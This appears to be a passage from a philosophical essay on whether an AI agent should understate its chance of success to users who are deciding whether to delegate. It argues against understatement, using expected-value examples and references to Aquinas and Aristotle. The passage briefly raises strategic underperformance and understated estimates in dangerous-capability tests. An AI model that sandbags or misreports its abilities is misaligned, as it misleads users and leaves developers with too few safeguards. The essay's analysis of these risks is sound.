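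Uncertainty about the estimate doesn't justify leaning towards understatement either. If an agent thinks its chance of success is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, its overall chance is 0.7, and the user gains 1 on average by delegating. Aquinas's truthful man, who understates when the exact truth is hard to state, might report 0.5, and the user would miss that gain. If the agent can easily find out which figure is right, it should do so before it answers.

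The best case for leaning towards understatement concerns users who don't give the figure enough weight. Suppose a man stands to lose 20 but delegates whenever he hears a figure above one-half. If the true chance is 0.6 and the agent reports it, he delegates and loses 2 on average. If the agent subtracts 0.15 and reports 0.45, he keeps the task. When the agent always subtracts 0.15, he delegates only if the true chance is above 0.65, which is almost exactly right for him. Aristotle's remark about jokes, that it matters what kind of people one is speaking to, might seem to apply here too.

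The agent often can't tell this man from a careful user with the same stakes. Understatement would lead the careful user to delegate only when the true chance was above about 0.82, and he would forgo up to 4.5 on each task he wrongly kept. Whether understatement does more good than harm depends on how many users of each kind there are and which tasks they bring. It doesn't help a user who ignores stated uncertainty completely, since he will delegate at a stated chance of 0.45 as readily as at 0.6.

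A lean towards understatement is also hard to sustain. If an agent gives itself a 45% chance of success on tasks that it completes 60% of the time, regular users will notice and adjust its estimates upwards. The problem is worse for developers. They would have trained the agent to state something other than its best estimate, which would make strategic underperformance harder to recognise. In a test for dangerous abilities, understatement is also incautious, because a low estimate may lead the developer to use too few safeguards.

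An agent can protect careless users without misstating anything if it keeps its estimate separate from its advice. It could say that it has a 60% chance of success and that, with so much to lose, the user should do the task himself. If failure would be serious and the user seems to be ignoring the figure, the agent could ask him to confirm, do only the part the user can undo, or decline the task and explain why. Similarly, a flute-player can turn down an engagement he would probably spoil without pretending to play worse than he does.
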